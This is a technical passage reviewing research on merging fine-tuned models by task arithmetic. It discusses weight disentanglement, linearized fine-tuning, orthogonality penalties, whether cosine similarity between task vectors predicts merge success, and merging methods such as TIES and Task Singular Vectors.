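The most informative result comes from models without pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on each task from random initial weights. These single-task models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. The untrained network has as many weights as the pre-trained one, so if high dimension alone made task vectors combine well, merging should have worked here too. Training from scratch probably moves the weights further, which would make merging harder, but even the best coefficient didn't help. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that disentanglement arises during pre-training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis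 that includes this work, still describes how it arises as an open question.

The definition of disentanglement assumes that each task has its own inputs, as digits and satellite photographs do. This is an important limit for editing language models. Someone who wants answers to be both shorter and more formal wants both edits to act on the same prompts, which disentanglement would rule out. The effects of these edits need to add up on shared inputs without changing other behaviors.

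Disentanglement also rules out helpful side effects. Ilharco and colleagues note that the MNIST vector can improve accuracy on SVHN, another dataset of digits. The cosine between these two tasks' vectors was among the largest, so some overlap between task vectors may be useful.

### The tangent-space approximation

One early explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds to the change almost linearly:

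f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + τᵀ∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, computed at θ0. The approximation keeps this gradient fixed as the weights change, much as a tangent line has a constant slope. The approximate, or *linearized*, model is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the image.

In a linearized model, the output changes from several task vectors add exactly. Their effects on accuracy can still interact, because accuracy depends on which output is largest. Ilharco and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two specialist models gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging their outputs, with a correlation of 0.99 across pairs. A linear response would produce this result, but the support is indirect, because two models can have similar accuracy even when their outputs differ quite a lot.

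Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the explanation by taking task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning and applying them to the linearized model. They also fine-tuned the linearized model itself, which gives different task vectors. These are the results for ViT-B/32 with all eight vectors:

| Fine-tuning | Model that receives the sum | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 48.4% | – |
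| Ordinary | Ordinary | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary | Linearized | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Linearized | Linearized | 76.5% | 85.4% |

The same ordinary task vectors lose 14 points of accuracy when the model is linearized, so merging them depends on nonlinear effects that linearization leaves out. Normalized accuracy rises only because the specialists get worse too. Dividing the merged model's accuracy (57.1%) by its normalized accuracy (81.9%) suggests that the specialists average around 70% in the linearized model.

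Fine-tuning the linearized model avoids most of that loss, and the merged model scores 5.1 points higher than one merged after ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is smaller in ViT-L/14, from 85.1% to 88.5%. Linearized fine-tuning also reduces the side effects of single edits. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted one task vector from ViT-B/32 to make it forget a task, accuracy on that task fell to 10.9% with linearized fine-tuning and 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, was about the same in both cases.

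A linear response isn't enough for merging to work either. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also linearized the randomly initialized ViT-B/32 and fine-tuned it on each task. The specialists averaged 27.8%, and the merged model scored 3.8%. Output changes add exactly in this model, so merging must have failed because each vector changed the model's outputs on the other tasks' inputs. Yoshida and colleagues found no benefit from linearizing the language model T5-small. With four text tasks, average accuracy was 74.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 73.0% after linearized.

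### When does one task vector leave another task alone?

The linearized model makes it possible to write down exactly what merging requires. With the vectors for tasks t and j, the output on an input x from task t is

f(x; θ0) + α_t·τ_tᵀ∇f(x) + α_j·τ_jᵀ∇f(x)

The last term is the side effect of task j's vector. It disappears for every coefficient only if

τ_jᵀ∇f(x) = 0 for every input x from task t

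A classifier has one output per class, each with its own gradient, so the condition must hold for every gradient. This is the gradient argument from steering, applied to weights and to each input separately. By contrast, orthogonality of the task vectors, τ_jᵀτ_t = 0, is a single equation that doesn't involve the inputs.

The two conditions are still related. Plain gradient descent on a linearized model only ever adds multiples of the gradients at the training inputs, so

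τ_t = c₁∇f(x₁) + c₂∇f(x₂) + …

and therefore

τ_jᵀτ_t = c₁·τ_jᵀ∇f(x₁) + c₂·τ_jᵀ∇f(x₂) + …

If task j's vector has no effect on any of task t's training inputs, every term on the right is zero and the two task vectors are orthogonal. The reverse doesn't follow, because nonzero terms can cancel. Suppose task t has two training inputs with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its task vector is their sum, (2, 0). The vector τ_j = (0, 1) is orthogonal to that sum, but adding it raises the output on the first input by 1 and lowers it on the second by 1.

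Orthogonality can replace the gradient condition if the gradients on all of task t's inputs lie very close to the direction of τ_t. If a gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with τ_t, a vector orthogonal to τ_t can still have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 with that gradient. At 0.99, the limit is still 0.14. Gradients in a classification task are unlikely to be that similar, since an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 require the model to raise different outputs.

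For very short fine-tuning, orthogonality gives a weaker guarantee, which covers a task's average loss but not its individual outputs. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) considers a single gradient step computed on a task's whole data set. The task vector is then the negative gradient of the task's average loss, multiplied by the step size, so adding the vectors for several tasks is exactly the same as taking one step of joint training on all of them. If two of these vectors are orthogonal, then to first order, adding one doesn't change the other task's average loss.

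Longer fine-tuning weakens this connection. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, treats task vectors from short fine-tuning as approximate negative gradients. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors approach their final direction early in fine-tuning, and that merges of two tasks stop improving after a few hundred steps. But they fine-tuned for 2,000 steps with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the resulting vector may not point along the gradient at the pre-trained weights.

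These relations suggest why successful task vectors are often nearly orthogonal. Suppose the gradients on one task's inputs are orthogonal to those on another's. Each linearized task vector is a sum of its own task's gradients, so it doesn't change the model's outputs on the other task's inputs. For the same reason, the two task vectors are orthogonal.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found signs of such a separation in ViT-B/32. The basic functions that the linearized model combines to make its predictions for RESISC45 were much larger on satellite images than on pictures of cars. They point out that this separation isn't strictly necessary, because functions that are large on the wrong inputs can cancel out.

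### Penalizing the side effect

Yoshida and colleagues turn the gradient condition into a measure they call τJp, for the product of a task vector τ and the Jacobian (the gradients of all the outputs). For tasks A and B, it is the average of

½·(|τ_Aᵀ∇f(x_B)|² + |τ_Bᵀ∇f(x_A)|²)

over inputs x_A and x_B from the two tasks. In linearized ViT-B/32, it was 4.1 for Cars and MNIST but 10.1 for the two satellite tasks. Pairs with lower values generally merged better. The correlation with normalized accuracy was −0.80 for ViT-B/32, −0.84 for ViT-B/16 and −0.61 for ViT-L/14. The plots also show pairs that Yoshida and colleagues had trained to have a low τJp, so part of the correlation may reflect a difference between training methods.

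A stronger test is to reduce τJp and see whether merging improves. While fine-tuning the linearized model on one task, Yoshida and colleagues add a penalty for changing its outputs on inputs from the others:

loss on own task + λ·|(θ − θ0)ᵀ∇f(x_other)|²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs example inputs from the other tasks but no labels, and it saves computation by penalizing one other task at each step, in rotation. For the satellite pair, τJp fell from 10.1 to 1.7. With all eight tasks in ViT-B/32, accuracy and normalized accuracy were:

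| Method | All coefficients 1 | Tuned coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.9% / 20.5% | 70.4% / 78.0% |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 55.4% / 61.7% | 74.3% / 85.0% |
| Linearized, with the penalty | 84.2% / 97.2% | 84.5% / 97.6% |

The penalty nearly eliminates the need to tune the coefficient and brings the merged model within 4 points of joint training's 87.8%. It doesn't weaken the specialists much. They average about 87% with or without it, judging by the ratio of the merged model's absolute accuracy to its normalized accuracy. With ViT-L/14, the merged model reached 90.8%, or 99.0% normalized.

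In the middle row, linearization rules out interactions between outputs, but adding the eight vectors at full strength still loses almost 40% of the specialists' accuracy. This loss comes from accumulated side effects, which the penalty targets directly.

In T5-small, the penalty raised average accuracy on the four text tasks from 73.0% to 82.7%. Most of the gain came from sentiment analysis, where normalized accuracy rose from 61.3% to 98.5%. Yoshida and colleagues suspect that, without the penalty, a grammar task that also uses single sentences had interfered with sentiment analysis.

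A developer may not know which tasks someone will add later. Yoshida and colleagues therefore also trained the eight tasks in sequence and penalized only effects on earlier tasks. This imposes only half of the pairwise conditions, but ViT-B/32 still reached 83.6%. The penalty can also improve existing linearized task vectors. For EuroSAT and SVHN, 100 extra training steps with the penalty raised normalized accuracy from about 97.5% to over 99%.

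The main drawback is that linearized models take two to three times as long to run. Yoshida and colleagues also leave tests on large language models to future work.

Newer methods address some of the practical problems. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) removes the need for other tasks' inputs during fine-tuning. The average of |τᵀ∇f(x)|² over a task's inputs equals τᵀGτ, where G is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, so the penalty can be computed from G without the data. G has a row and a column for every weight, so the method approximates each layer's part of G as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) uses a similar penalty to train a linearized teacher, then trains an ordinary model to imitate it.

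### Do separate features explain disentanglement?

The gradient condition specifies what a good task vector must do, but doesn't explain why a pre-trained model should make that possible. Liu, Yin and colleagues propose in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) that pre-trained models use different features for different tasks. In their account, each column of a layer's weight matrix computes one feature from the layer's input. *Task-feature specialization* means that no feature affects the output on two different tasks.

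If this were true, disentanglement would follow in the linearized model. The side effect of task j on an input from task t is a sum over columns. Each term is the change task j made to a column multiplied by the gradient for that column on the input. If task t doesn't use the column's feature, the gradient is zero. If task t does use it, task j doesn't, so fine-tuning on task j had no reason to change the column. Either way, the term is zero. The argument is sound, but it only requires the tasks to use separate columns, which need not be orthogonal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often share features, so perfect specialization is rare.

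They then argue that specialization makes the pre-trained weights orthogonal, meaning that columns serving different tasks are at right angles. This part is much less convincing. One step claims that features for different tasks must be uncorrelated, because otherwise changing one would change the other and so affect the wrong task. But two features can be correlated without either affecting the other. For example, a feature for wheels and a feature for the curves of handwritten digits might be correlated because both respond to round shapes.

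Another step assumes that normalization makes the entries of a layer's input uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Normalization layers in transformers rescale each token's activation, but they don't remove correlations between its entries or equalize their variances. When the variances are unequal, uncorrelated features can have weights that aren't orthogonal, just as orthogonal directions gave correlated readings in the causal inner product example.

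As evidence for specialization, Liu and colleagues measured the angles between weight columns in CLIP ViT-B/16 and found a sharp peak at 90°. Random columns would also produce this peak, because most of the model's weight columns have 768 entries, and two random vectors of that size are typically within about 2° of a right angle. The peak also includes pairs of columns for the same task, whereas specialization predicts right angles only between columns for different tasks.

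Liu and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to argue that orthogonal weights are still a useful clue to specialization. If specialization always produces orthogonality, then observing orthogonality multiplies the probability of specialization by 1/P(orthogonality). That factor is large only if orthogonal weights are rare. If 95% of models have them, a 10% prior probability of specialization rises only to 10.5%.

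### Enforcing orthogonality with OrthoReg

Liu and colleagues are explicit that orthogonality "should not be seen as a direct cause of disentanglement". They regard it as a consequence of specialization, but one that is easier to enforce. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

λ·Σ |ΔWᵀΔW − I|²

Here ΔW is the change to a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the layers. The penalty uses no information about other tasks, and it is zero when the columns of ΔW all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another.

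OrthoReg's penalty enforces a consequence of specialization, but that doesn't necessarily produce specialization and may even work against it. Under specialization, fine-tuning leaves the columns for other tasks' features unchanged. OrthoReg penalizes those columns because their changes have length 0 instead of 1.

Liu and colleagues give a separate proof that OrthoReg promotes disentanglement even when tasks share features. They first replace the gradient on each of task t's inputs with the task vector τ_t, which requires the close alignment discussed above. They then treat the weight changes for two tasks as independent random matrices with orthonormal columns, and show that their average overlap is zero.

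That last step relies on independence alone. Independent random matrices have an average overlap of zero whether or not their columns are orthonormal, and in both cases the cosine between two matrices with m rows and d columns has a standard deviation of 1/√(md). Real task vectors aren't independent in this way, since they start from the same weights and often involve similar images.

In practice, OrthoReg does make task vectors more orthogonal, and it improves merging:

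| Model and fine-tuning | Merged accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Specialists (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 70.3% | 77.6% | 91% |
| ViT-B/32, with OrthoReg | 73.4% | 93.9% | 78% |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary | 84.1% | 89.2% | 94% |
| ViT-L/14, with OrthoReg | 88.2% | 100.1% | 88% |

The last column estimates the specialists' accuracy by dividing merged accuracy by normalized accuracy. The estimate is approximate because normalized accuracy averages the ratios for separate tasks. It suggests that much of the rise in normalized accuracy comes from weaker specialists. If the ViT-B/32 specialists had stayed at 91%, the merged model's 73.4% would be a normalized accuracy of about 81%, a gain of only 3 points instead of 16. Liu and colleagues interpret the 100.1% for ViT-L/14 as a sign of almost no interference, but it also means that the merged model is only about as accurate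 as the specialists, which fine-tuning with OrthoReg made worse.

The gains of 3 and 4 points in merged accuracy are still useful. OrthoReg also adds much less training time than linearized fine-tuning. On the Cars task in ViT-L/14, the increases were 12% and 78%. OrthoReg's best version, which fine-tunes only the attention layers, reached 80.9% in ViT-B/32 and 90.4% in ViT-L/14, while the direct penalty of Yoshida and colleagues reached 84.2% and 90.8%.

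OrthoReg could help for reasons other than orthogonality. It limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights, and Ilharco and colleagues had already found that task vectors from fine-tuning with lower learning rates merge better. A fair comparison would therefore include specialists made equally weak by a lower learning rate or fewer training steps. Measuring τJp with and without OrthoReg would also show whether OrthoReg reduces the vectors' effects on each other's inputs or only widens the angles between them.

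## Can the angle between task vectors predict whether a merge will work?

The angle between task vectors only roughly predicts whether a merge will work. A large cosine probably harms the merge, but task vectors for different tasks usually have cosines close to zero, and within that narrow range the angle barely helps predict which merges will succeed. The lengths of the vectors and direct tests of the models' behavior are more informative.

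### The case for the angle

Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, argue that task vectors should be orthogonal. They compare a task's loss in the merged model with its loss when only that task's vector, τ_i, is added. For small vectors, the difference is roughly the sum of the other vectors' effects on this loss, which depend on its gradient. Computing the gradient requires the task's data, so they replace it with a negative multiple of τ_i. The effect of another task's vector τ_j is then proportional to −τ_i·τ_j, so the difference vanishes when the vectors are orthogonal.

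Because of the minus sign, the formula predicts that adding one task vector *lowers* the other task's loss when their cosine is positive. It predicts harm only when the cosine is negative, so if positive cosines hurt merges, the reason must be something the first-order formula leaves out.

Positive cosines between task vectors seem to hurt merging. According to McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and colleagues raised these cosines while holding each specialist's performance fixed, and the merged model collapsed. A likely cause is overshooting along the direction the vectors share. Suppose each of eight task vectors is the sum of a part of its own and a part common to all eight, where all these parts have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Any two task vectors then have a cosine of 0.5. When the eight vectors are added, their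 separate parts have a combined length of √8, or about 2.83, while the common part has length 8. Even if the sum is scaled by a coefficient of 0.3, the merged model moves 2.4 times as far along the common direction as any specialist did.

Xiong and colleagues reduce the overlap by subtracting the same vector δ from every task vector. They choose δ to make the cosines small while keeping δ short. This raised average accuracy on the eight image tasks from 69.1% to 75.2% in ViT-B/32 and from 84.5% to 87.5% in ViT-L/14. On eight language tasks, normalized scores rose from 67.8% to 68.3% in RoBERTa-Base and from 70.9% to 74.5% in RoBERTa-Large.

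Some of this gain may come from making the combined edit smaller. If all the task vectors had the same length and the same cosine with each other, δ would be a fraction of their average, and subtracting it would be the same as lowering the coefficient. In ViT-B/32, the method did about as well as a plain sum at coefficients up to 0.2 and better only above that. But shrinking can't explain the whole gain, because plain sums with tuned coefficients reached only 70% to 71% in other papers.

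### Two specialists trained by reinforcement learning

McClendon's own experiment also seems to favor small cosines. McClendon used reinforcement learning to train three copies of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks in simulated apps. One copy trained on easy tasks, one on medium tasks and one on both. McClendon then merged the easy-task and medium-task copies, once with TIES (described below) and once with RAM+, which averages the weight changes that both copies made and amplifies those that only one made.

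| Model | Tasks completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.6% | – |
| Easy-task specialist | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| Medium-task specialist | 13.7% | 0.52 |
| Trained on both | 16.1% | 0.54 |
| Merged with TIES | 14.3% | 0.45 |
| Merged with RAM+ | 15.5% | 0.46 |

The specialists' task vectors had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, depending on the checkpoint. For comparison, random vectors of the same form had cosines below 0.0001, and task vectors from two points in one specialist's training had a cosine of about 0.8. McClendon takes the near-zero cosine as a favorable sign and notes that the merges completed about as many tasks as the model trained on both.

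This is weak evidence about angles, because a single pair can't show that success varies with the cosine. The merges also may not have fully succeeded. With only 168 test tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by about five percentage points. On partial credit, the two merges scored significantly below the model trained on both, although McClendon warns against reading much into that measure because each model was trained only once. McClendon also cautions that two task vectors can have a small overall cosine and still overlap heavily in the directions that matter most within each layer.

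Choosing pairs for their low cosines could even backfire by favoring specialists that have barely started training. Over nine rounds of training, the cosine between task vectors rose from 0.002 to 0.103 as the vectors grew about fourfold.

### Twenty-eight measures on 190 pairs

*Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies merges of CLIP models fine-tuned separately on 20 image tasks. The researchers merged all 190 pairs with five methods. Before merging, they computed 28 measures of how each pair was related, then compared these with the merged model's normalized accuracy, averaged over the two tasks.

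The cosine between the task vectors was almost useless for predicting whether a merge would work. Its correlation with success ranged from −0.001 to 0.082, depending on the merging method. Even if the 190 pairs were independent, a correlation would have to reach about 0.14 to stand out from chance, and they aren't independent, since each task appears in 19 of them. A weak relationship could therefore exist, but it would be too weak to help anyone choose a pair. In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) also found no clear correlation between each task's improvement in the eight-task merge and the cosine between its vector and the sum.

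Combining the measures worked better. Zhou and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of all 28 to the pairs from 19 tasks and tested it on the pairs that included the remaining task. The average correlation with success was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the model and merging method, which corresponds to roughly 20% to 49% of the variation. They then left out one group of measures at a time:

| Measures left out | Change in correlation, ViT-B/16 | Change in correlation, ViT-B/32 |
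|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −0.149 | −0.131 |
| Overlap of singular subspaces | −0.045 | −0.014 |
| Activations | +0.002 | −0.059 |
| Task vectors (angle, distance, length) | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Effective rank | +0.020 | +0.012 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that gradient alignment is the most consistent sign of a good merge. But the gradient measures with the most weight are distances between the two models' gradients, which depend on length as well as angle. When two vectors are nearly orthogonal, their lengths almost entirely determine the distance between them. The cosine between the gradients for CLIP's image encoder correlated with success at only −0.03 to 0.09, while the distance between them correlated at −0.06 to −0.26.

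The same pattern appears for the task vectors, where distance predicted success slightly better than the cosine did. Pairs with small gradients and short task vectors may simply merge better, regardless of the angles. In a small follow-up experiment, Zhou and colleagues penalized large gradients during fine-tuning, which kept the specialists closer to the pre-trained model. Merging improved slightly on average for four of the five methods.

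Unlike these measures, τJp from *Mastering Task Arithmetic* estimates the side effect itself. It correlated more strongly with success, though the tests used linearized models and fewer tasks.

The best predictor also depends on the merging method. The dot product between the two models' average activations correlated with merge success at 0.57 for Task Singular Vectors, but at −0.08 for TIES. The cosine between two task vectors doesn't depend on the method, so it can't explain why a pair merges well with one method and badly with another.

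### Why a harmful overlap can be a poor predictor

Raising the cosines between task vectors ruins a merge, but the cosines of real pairs are too similar to one another to predict whether a merge will work.

Suppose each increase of 0.01 in the cosine between two task vectors lowers the merged model's accuracy by half a percentage point. A cosine of 0.5 would then lower accuracy by 25 points. If the cosines of real pairs have a standard deviation of 0.01, differences in cosine change accuracy by only about half a point. If other differences between pairs change accuracy by about 5 points, the correlation between cosine and accuracy is −0.10, which a study of 190 pairs would probably not detect. If the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead, the correlation would be −0.89, even though the effect of a given increase in cosine is the same.

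The angle is therefore most useful for catching unusual cases. For example, someone might fine-tune two specialists from a chat model but compute their task vectors by subtracting the weights of the base model. Both vectors would contain the whole difference between the base and chat models, and adding them would apply it twice. A large cosine would reveal the mistake. A cosine of 0.01 rather than 0.03 is not a good reason to prefer one pair of specialists to another.

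### Choosing pairs of randomly perturbed models

Ji and colleagues tested whether geometry helps in choosing which randomly perturbed models to merge. For each of five language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, they made five pools of 5,000 perturbed copies. Seven tasks gave 21 pairs for each pool, or 525 cases in total.

In each case, they kept up to 50 promising copies per task and ranked the possible pairs of copies. They tried the ten best pairs with five sets of coefficients each and chose the merge that did best on separate validation questions. If no merge improved both tasks on those questions, they returned the original model. They ranked the pairs in three ways, first by quality alone (how well the copies did on both tasks), and then with a penalty for one of two kinds of overlap:

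| How pairs were ranked | Both tasks improved | Average change on the worse-off task |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 49.1% (258 cases) | +0.49 points |
| Quality and cosine | 50.5% (265 cases) | +0.54 points |
| Quality and layerwise subspace overlap | 53.1% (279 cases) | +0.61 points |

Subspace overlap measures how much two edits share the same main directions within each layer. Compared with ranking by quality alone, penalizing overlap turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. If the 45 changes were independent coin flips, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. Compared with ranking with the cosine, it turned 28 failures into successes and 14 successes into failures, a split that would occur about 4% of the time. But the cases share tasks, test questions and pools of models, so these percentages overstate the strength of the evidence.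 Ji and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

The seven extra successes from adding the cosine are probably noise. Independent random perturbations of over a billion weights typically have a cosine below 0.00003. The quality scores change in much larger steps because they come from 200 questions per task. If the perturbations were independent and random, a penalty based on their cosine did little more than randomly reorder pairs with equal quality scores.

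Subspace overlap would also be nearly constant for perturbations like these. Yet doubling the weight of the overlap penalty from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the success rate from 51.8% to 53.1%, which couldn't happen if the penalty only broke ties. The perturbations may therefore have had some structure that the overlap measure detected.

Even if the benefit of subspace overlap is real, it amounts to one more success in every 25 merges, which is still useful because computing the overlap requires no extra runs of the model. But testing the models' behavior made a much bigger difference. Averaging the best copy for each task, without the other checks, improved both tasks in 26.9% of cases, compared with 49.1% for ranking by quality with the checks. Picking one copy that was good at both tasks, without merging, succeeded in 49.7%. Even with the best ranking, at least one task got worse in 17.1% of cases.

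### When one task vector is much longer

Two orthogonal task vectors can combine badly because one is longer than the other. If the longer vector has length 1 and the shorter one has length r, their sum has length √(1 + r²) by Pythagoras's theorem. The sum's cosine similarity is 1/√(1 + r²) with the longer vector and r/√(1 + r²) with the shorter one.

| Length ratio r | Cosine of sum with longer vector | Cosine of sum with shorter vector |
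|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1/2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1/6 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *DisTaC* and show that ordinary training choices can produce such ratios. Increasing the learning rate tenfold made the task vectors in ViT-B/32 five to seven times as long. When they used the higher rate for just one of the eight image tasks, normalized accuracy fell from 78.0% to 71.8% for a plain sum and from 82.0% to 66.4% for TIES.

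Yoshida and colleagues argue that the merged model loses the short vector's task because the sum of the task vectors barely points along that vector. But the sum still contains the whole short vector, which in a linearized model would change the outputs as much as it does alone. The harm more likely comes from the long vector's side effects, which grow with its length. Lowering the coefficient to control these side effects also weakens the other seven task vectors.

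Their repair, DisTaC, shrinks the long vector and then trains the weakened specialist on unlabeled examples to reproduce its earlier outputs. This raised normalized accuracy to 78.2% for the plain sum and 81.0% for TIES, about the same as before the learning rate changed. Shrinking the long vector worked better than stretching the short ones.

Yoshida and colleagues also found that merging works less well when the specialists are less confident. When they used label smoothing, a common technique that discourages a classifier from being completely certain, for all eight tasks, the plain sum's normalized accuracy fell from 78.0% to 58.3%, even though the specialists were about as accurate as before. When a model only slightly prefers the right answer, a small disturbance from another task vector is probably enough to change it.

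### Conflicting signs

TIES, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in *TIES-Merging* (2023), looks for conflicts one weight at a time. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the two problems it addresses: fine-tuning leaves many small, noisy changes in the weights, and different specialists may need to change the same weight in opposite directions. The method has three steps:

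1. Set the smallest entries of each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries with that sign and discard the others.

The result is then multiplied by a coefficient and added to the pre-trained weights. Here is an invented example with three weights, where the first step removes entries smaller than 1:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
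|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | +4 | +0.1 | −2 |
| Task B | +3 | −0.2 | +3 |
| Task C | −5 | +6 | +0.1 |
| Plain average | +0.67 | +1.97 | +0.37 |
| TIES | +3.5 | +6 | +3 |

TIES keeps changes that a plain average nearly cancels. But it drops task C's change to weight 1, even though that change is the largest of the three, because the changes from tasks A and B are larger combined.

Two task vectors can be orthogonal and still have opposite signs in half their entries, as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) do. Nearly orthogonal vectors with few zeros typically show about this much sign conflict. In McClendon's pair of specialists, the signs agreed on 51.9% of the weights that both had changed, about what chance would give. With only two task vectors, TIES resolves each conflict by keeping the larger entry, and McClendon argues that this choice is essentially arbitrary when the vectors are unrelated.

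The benefits of TIES are correspondingly mixed. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, it raised accuracy on the eight image tasks from 69.1% to 72.4% with ViT-B/32 but lowered the normalized score on the language tasks from 67.8% to 64.7% with RoBERTa-Base.

Resolving conflicts in this way can also make orthogonal changes affect each other. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) splits each task vector into two orthogonal parts, one that rotates the structure of the pre-trained weights and one that contains all other changes. A plain sum is the same whether the parts are merged separately or together, but the result of TIES can differ. Suppose that, for some weight, the two parts are +2 and −3 in one specialist and +1 and +3 in another. The totals are −1 and +4, so TIES keeps the positive sign and discards the first specialist's entire change, including the +2, which had the same sign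 as the second specialist's +1.

Wang and colleagues merged five specialists based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that applying TIES to each part separately improved average results in coding and mathematics. Their full method, DiGA, averaged 59.2% on five tasks, compared with 57.9% for TIES, 57.3% for a plain sum and 60.2% for the separate specialists. DiGA also makes the specialists' vectors orthogonal and adjusts their lengths, so the separation may account for only part of the gain.

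### Singular vectors

A task vector lists all the weight changes in one long row, but a layer uses its weights as a matrix. The *singular value decomposition* writes a layer's change as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the layer's input with v, multiplies it by the number σ, and adds that multiple of u to the layer's output. The edit therefore responds to the input along the v's (right singular vectors) and changes the output along the u's (left singular vectors). The v's are orthogonal to each other, and so are the u's. The pieces with the largest *singular values* σ account for most of the edit, and their v's and u's span its main *singular subspaces*.

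Two edits can use the same directions and still have a cosine of zero. Suppose edit A multiplies the first entry of the input by 2 and the second by 1, while edit B multiplies them by 1 and −2. Written as lists of weights, the edits are (2, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −2), which are orthogonal. Edit B reinforces edit A on the input (1, 0) but reverses its effect on the input (0, 1).

More generally, the dot product between two edits is a sum over all pairs of their pieces:

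Σ σ_k·σ'_l·(u_k·u'_l)·(v_k·v'_l)

The total can be zero because positive and negative terms cancel, as they do for A and B. It is also zero when the edits respond to the same inputs but change the output in orthogonal directions. In that case, each edit changes the layer's output on the other's inputs, which is how side effects begin.

Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues based a merging method, Task Singular Vectors, on these overlaps. It keeps only the strongest singular vectors of each task's change, then adjusts them so that all the tasks' vectors are orthogonal to each other. Dropping the weaker ones leaves enough dimensions for this. In a layer 768 dimensions wide, eight tasks can each have 96 directions to themselves, and twenty can each have 38.

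According to *Model Merging*, shrinking the task vectors by a factor equal to the number of tasks preserved 99% of the accuracy. Removing the overlap then improved ViT-B/32 merges of 8, 14 and 20 tasks, and the two steps together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The results for language models are less consistent. The method scored 56.5% with the five Llama specialists of Wang and colleagues, slightly below a plain sum, and 56.2% with specialists they had fine-tuned differently, about two points above the plain sum.

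### Does subspace overlap help or harm?

Marczak and colleagues find that overlap between tasks goes with better results, whereas Task Singular Vectors removes overlap and Ji and colleagues prefer pairs that have little of it. Marczak and colleagues measured how much of each task's weight change lies within the main output directions of the merged change. Across the eight image tasks, this measure correlated at 0.88 with how much of the specialist's improvement the merged model kept. Digit and traffic-sign recognition overlapped with each other and did well, as did the two satellite tasks. Textures, car models and scenes overlapped less with other tasks and did poorly.

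With only eight tasks, another plausible explanation is that the same loss of accuracy takes a larger share of the gain on tasks that improve less with fine-tuning. In the data from Xiong and colleagues, fine-tuning raises accuracy by 66 points on house numbers but by only 17 on scenes. Losing 10 points to merging would therefore erase 15% of the gain on house numbers and 59% on scenes. Scenes and car models, where fine-tuning adds the least, are also among the tasks with little overlap. Both did worse in the plain merged model than in CLIP without fine-tuning, with accuracy falling from 62.3% to 55.2% on scenes and from 59.7% to 54.9% on car models.

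Marczak and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't require the tasks to overlap. Adding task vectors strengthens the directions that several tasks share and leaves the others weak. Their method, Iso-C, replaces each singular value of the summed change with the average of them all, so values of 9, 2 and 1 would each become 4. This gives more weight to directions that only one task uses. A further version, Iso-CTS, replaces the weakest directions with ones taken from individual tasks.

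Zhou and colleagues also report that overlap between the main input directions helps, because it had a positive weight in their combined predictor. But overlap alone had a slightly negative correlation with success for three of the five methods, including Task Singular Vectors, where its weight was largest. The positive weight therefore describes what overlap adds after accounting for the other measures, and doesn't mean that overlapping pairs merged better overall.

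Part of the disagreement may arise because overlap shows only that two edits use the same directions, not whether their effects along those directions are compatible. Edits A and B overlap completely, but they reinforce each other on one input and conflict on another. Specialists for related tasks may overlap because the tasks require similar changes, which would make overlap a good sign. This explanation doesn't apply to random perturbations. Ji and colleagues also conclude that whether high or low overlap is better depends on how the models were made and merged.

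### From pairs to larger merges

Even a perfect predictor for pairs wouldn't be enough to determine whether three or more task vectors can be merged, partly because side effects accumulate. If each task vector lowers accuracy on every other task by 2 points and a developer can accept a loss of 3 points per task, any two can be merged. Merging three would lower accuracy on each task by 4 points, which is more than the developer can accept.

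Three edits can also interact even when no two of them do. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + y + z − 2.5), and three orthogonal edits each raise a different input from 0 to 1. The neuron outputs 0 with any one or two of the edits but 0.5 with all three, so testing every pair would miss the interaction.

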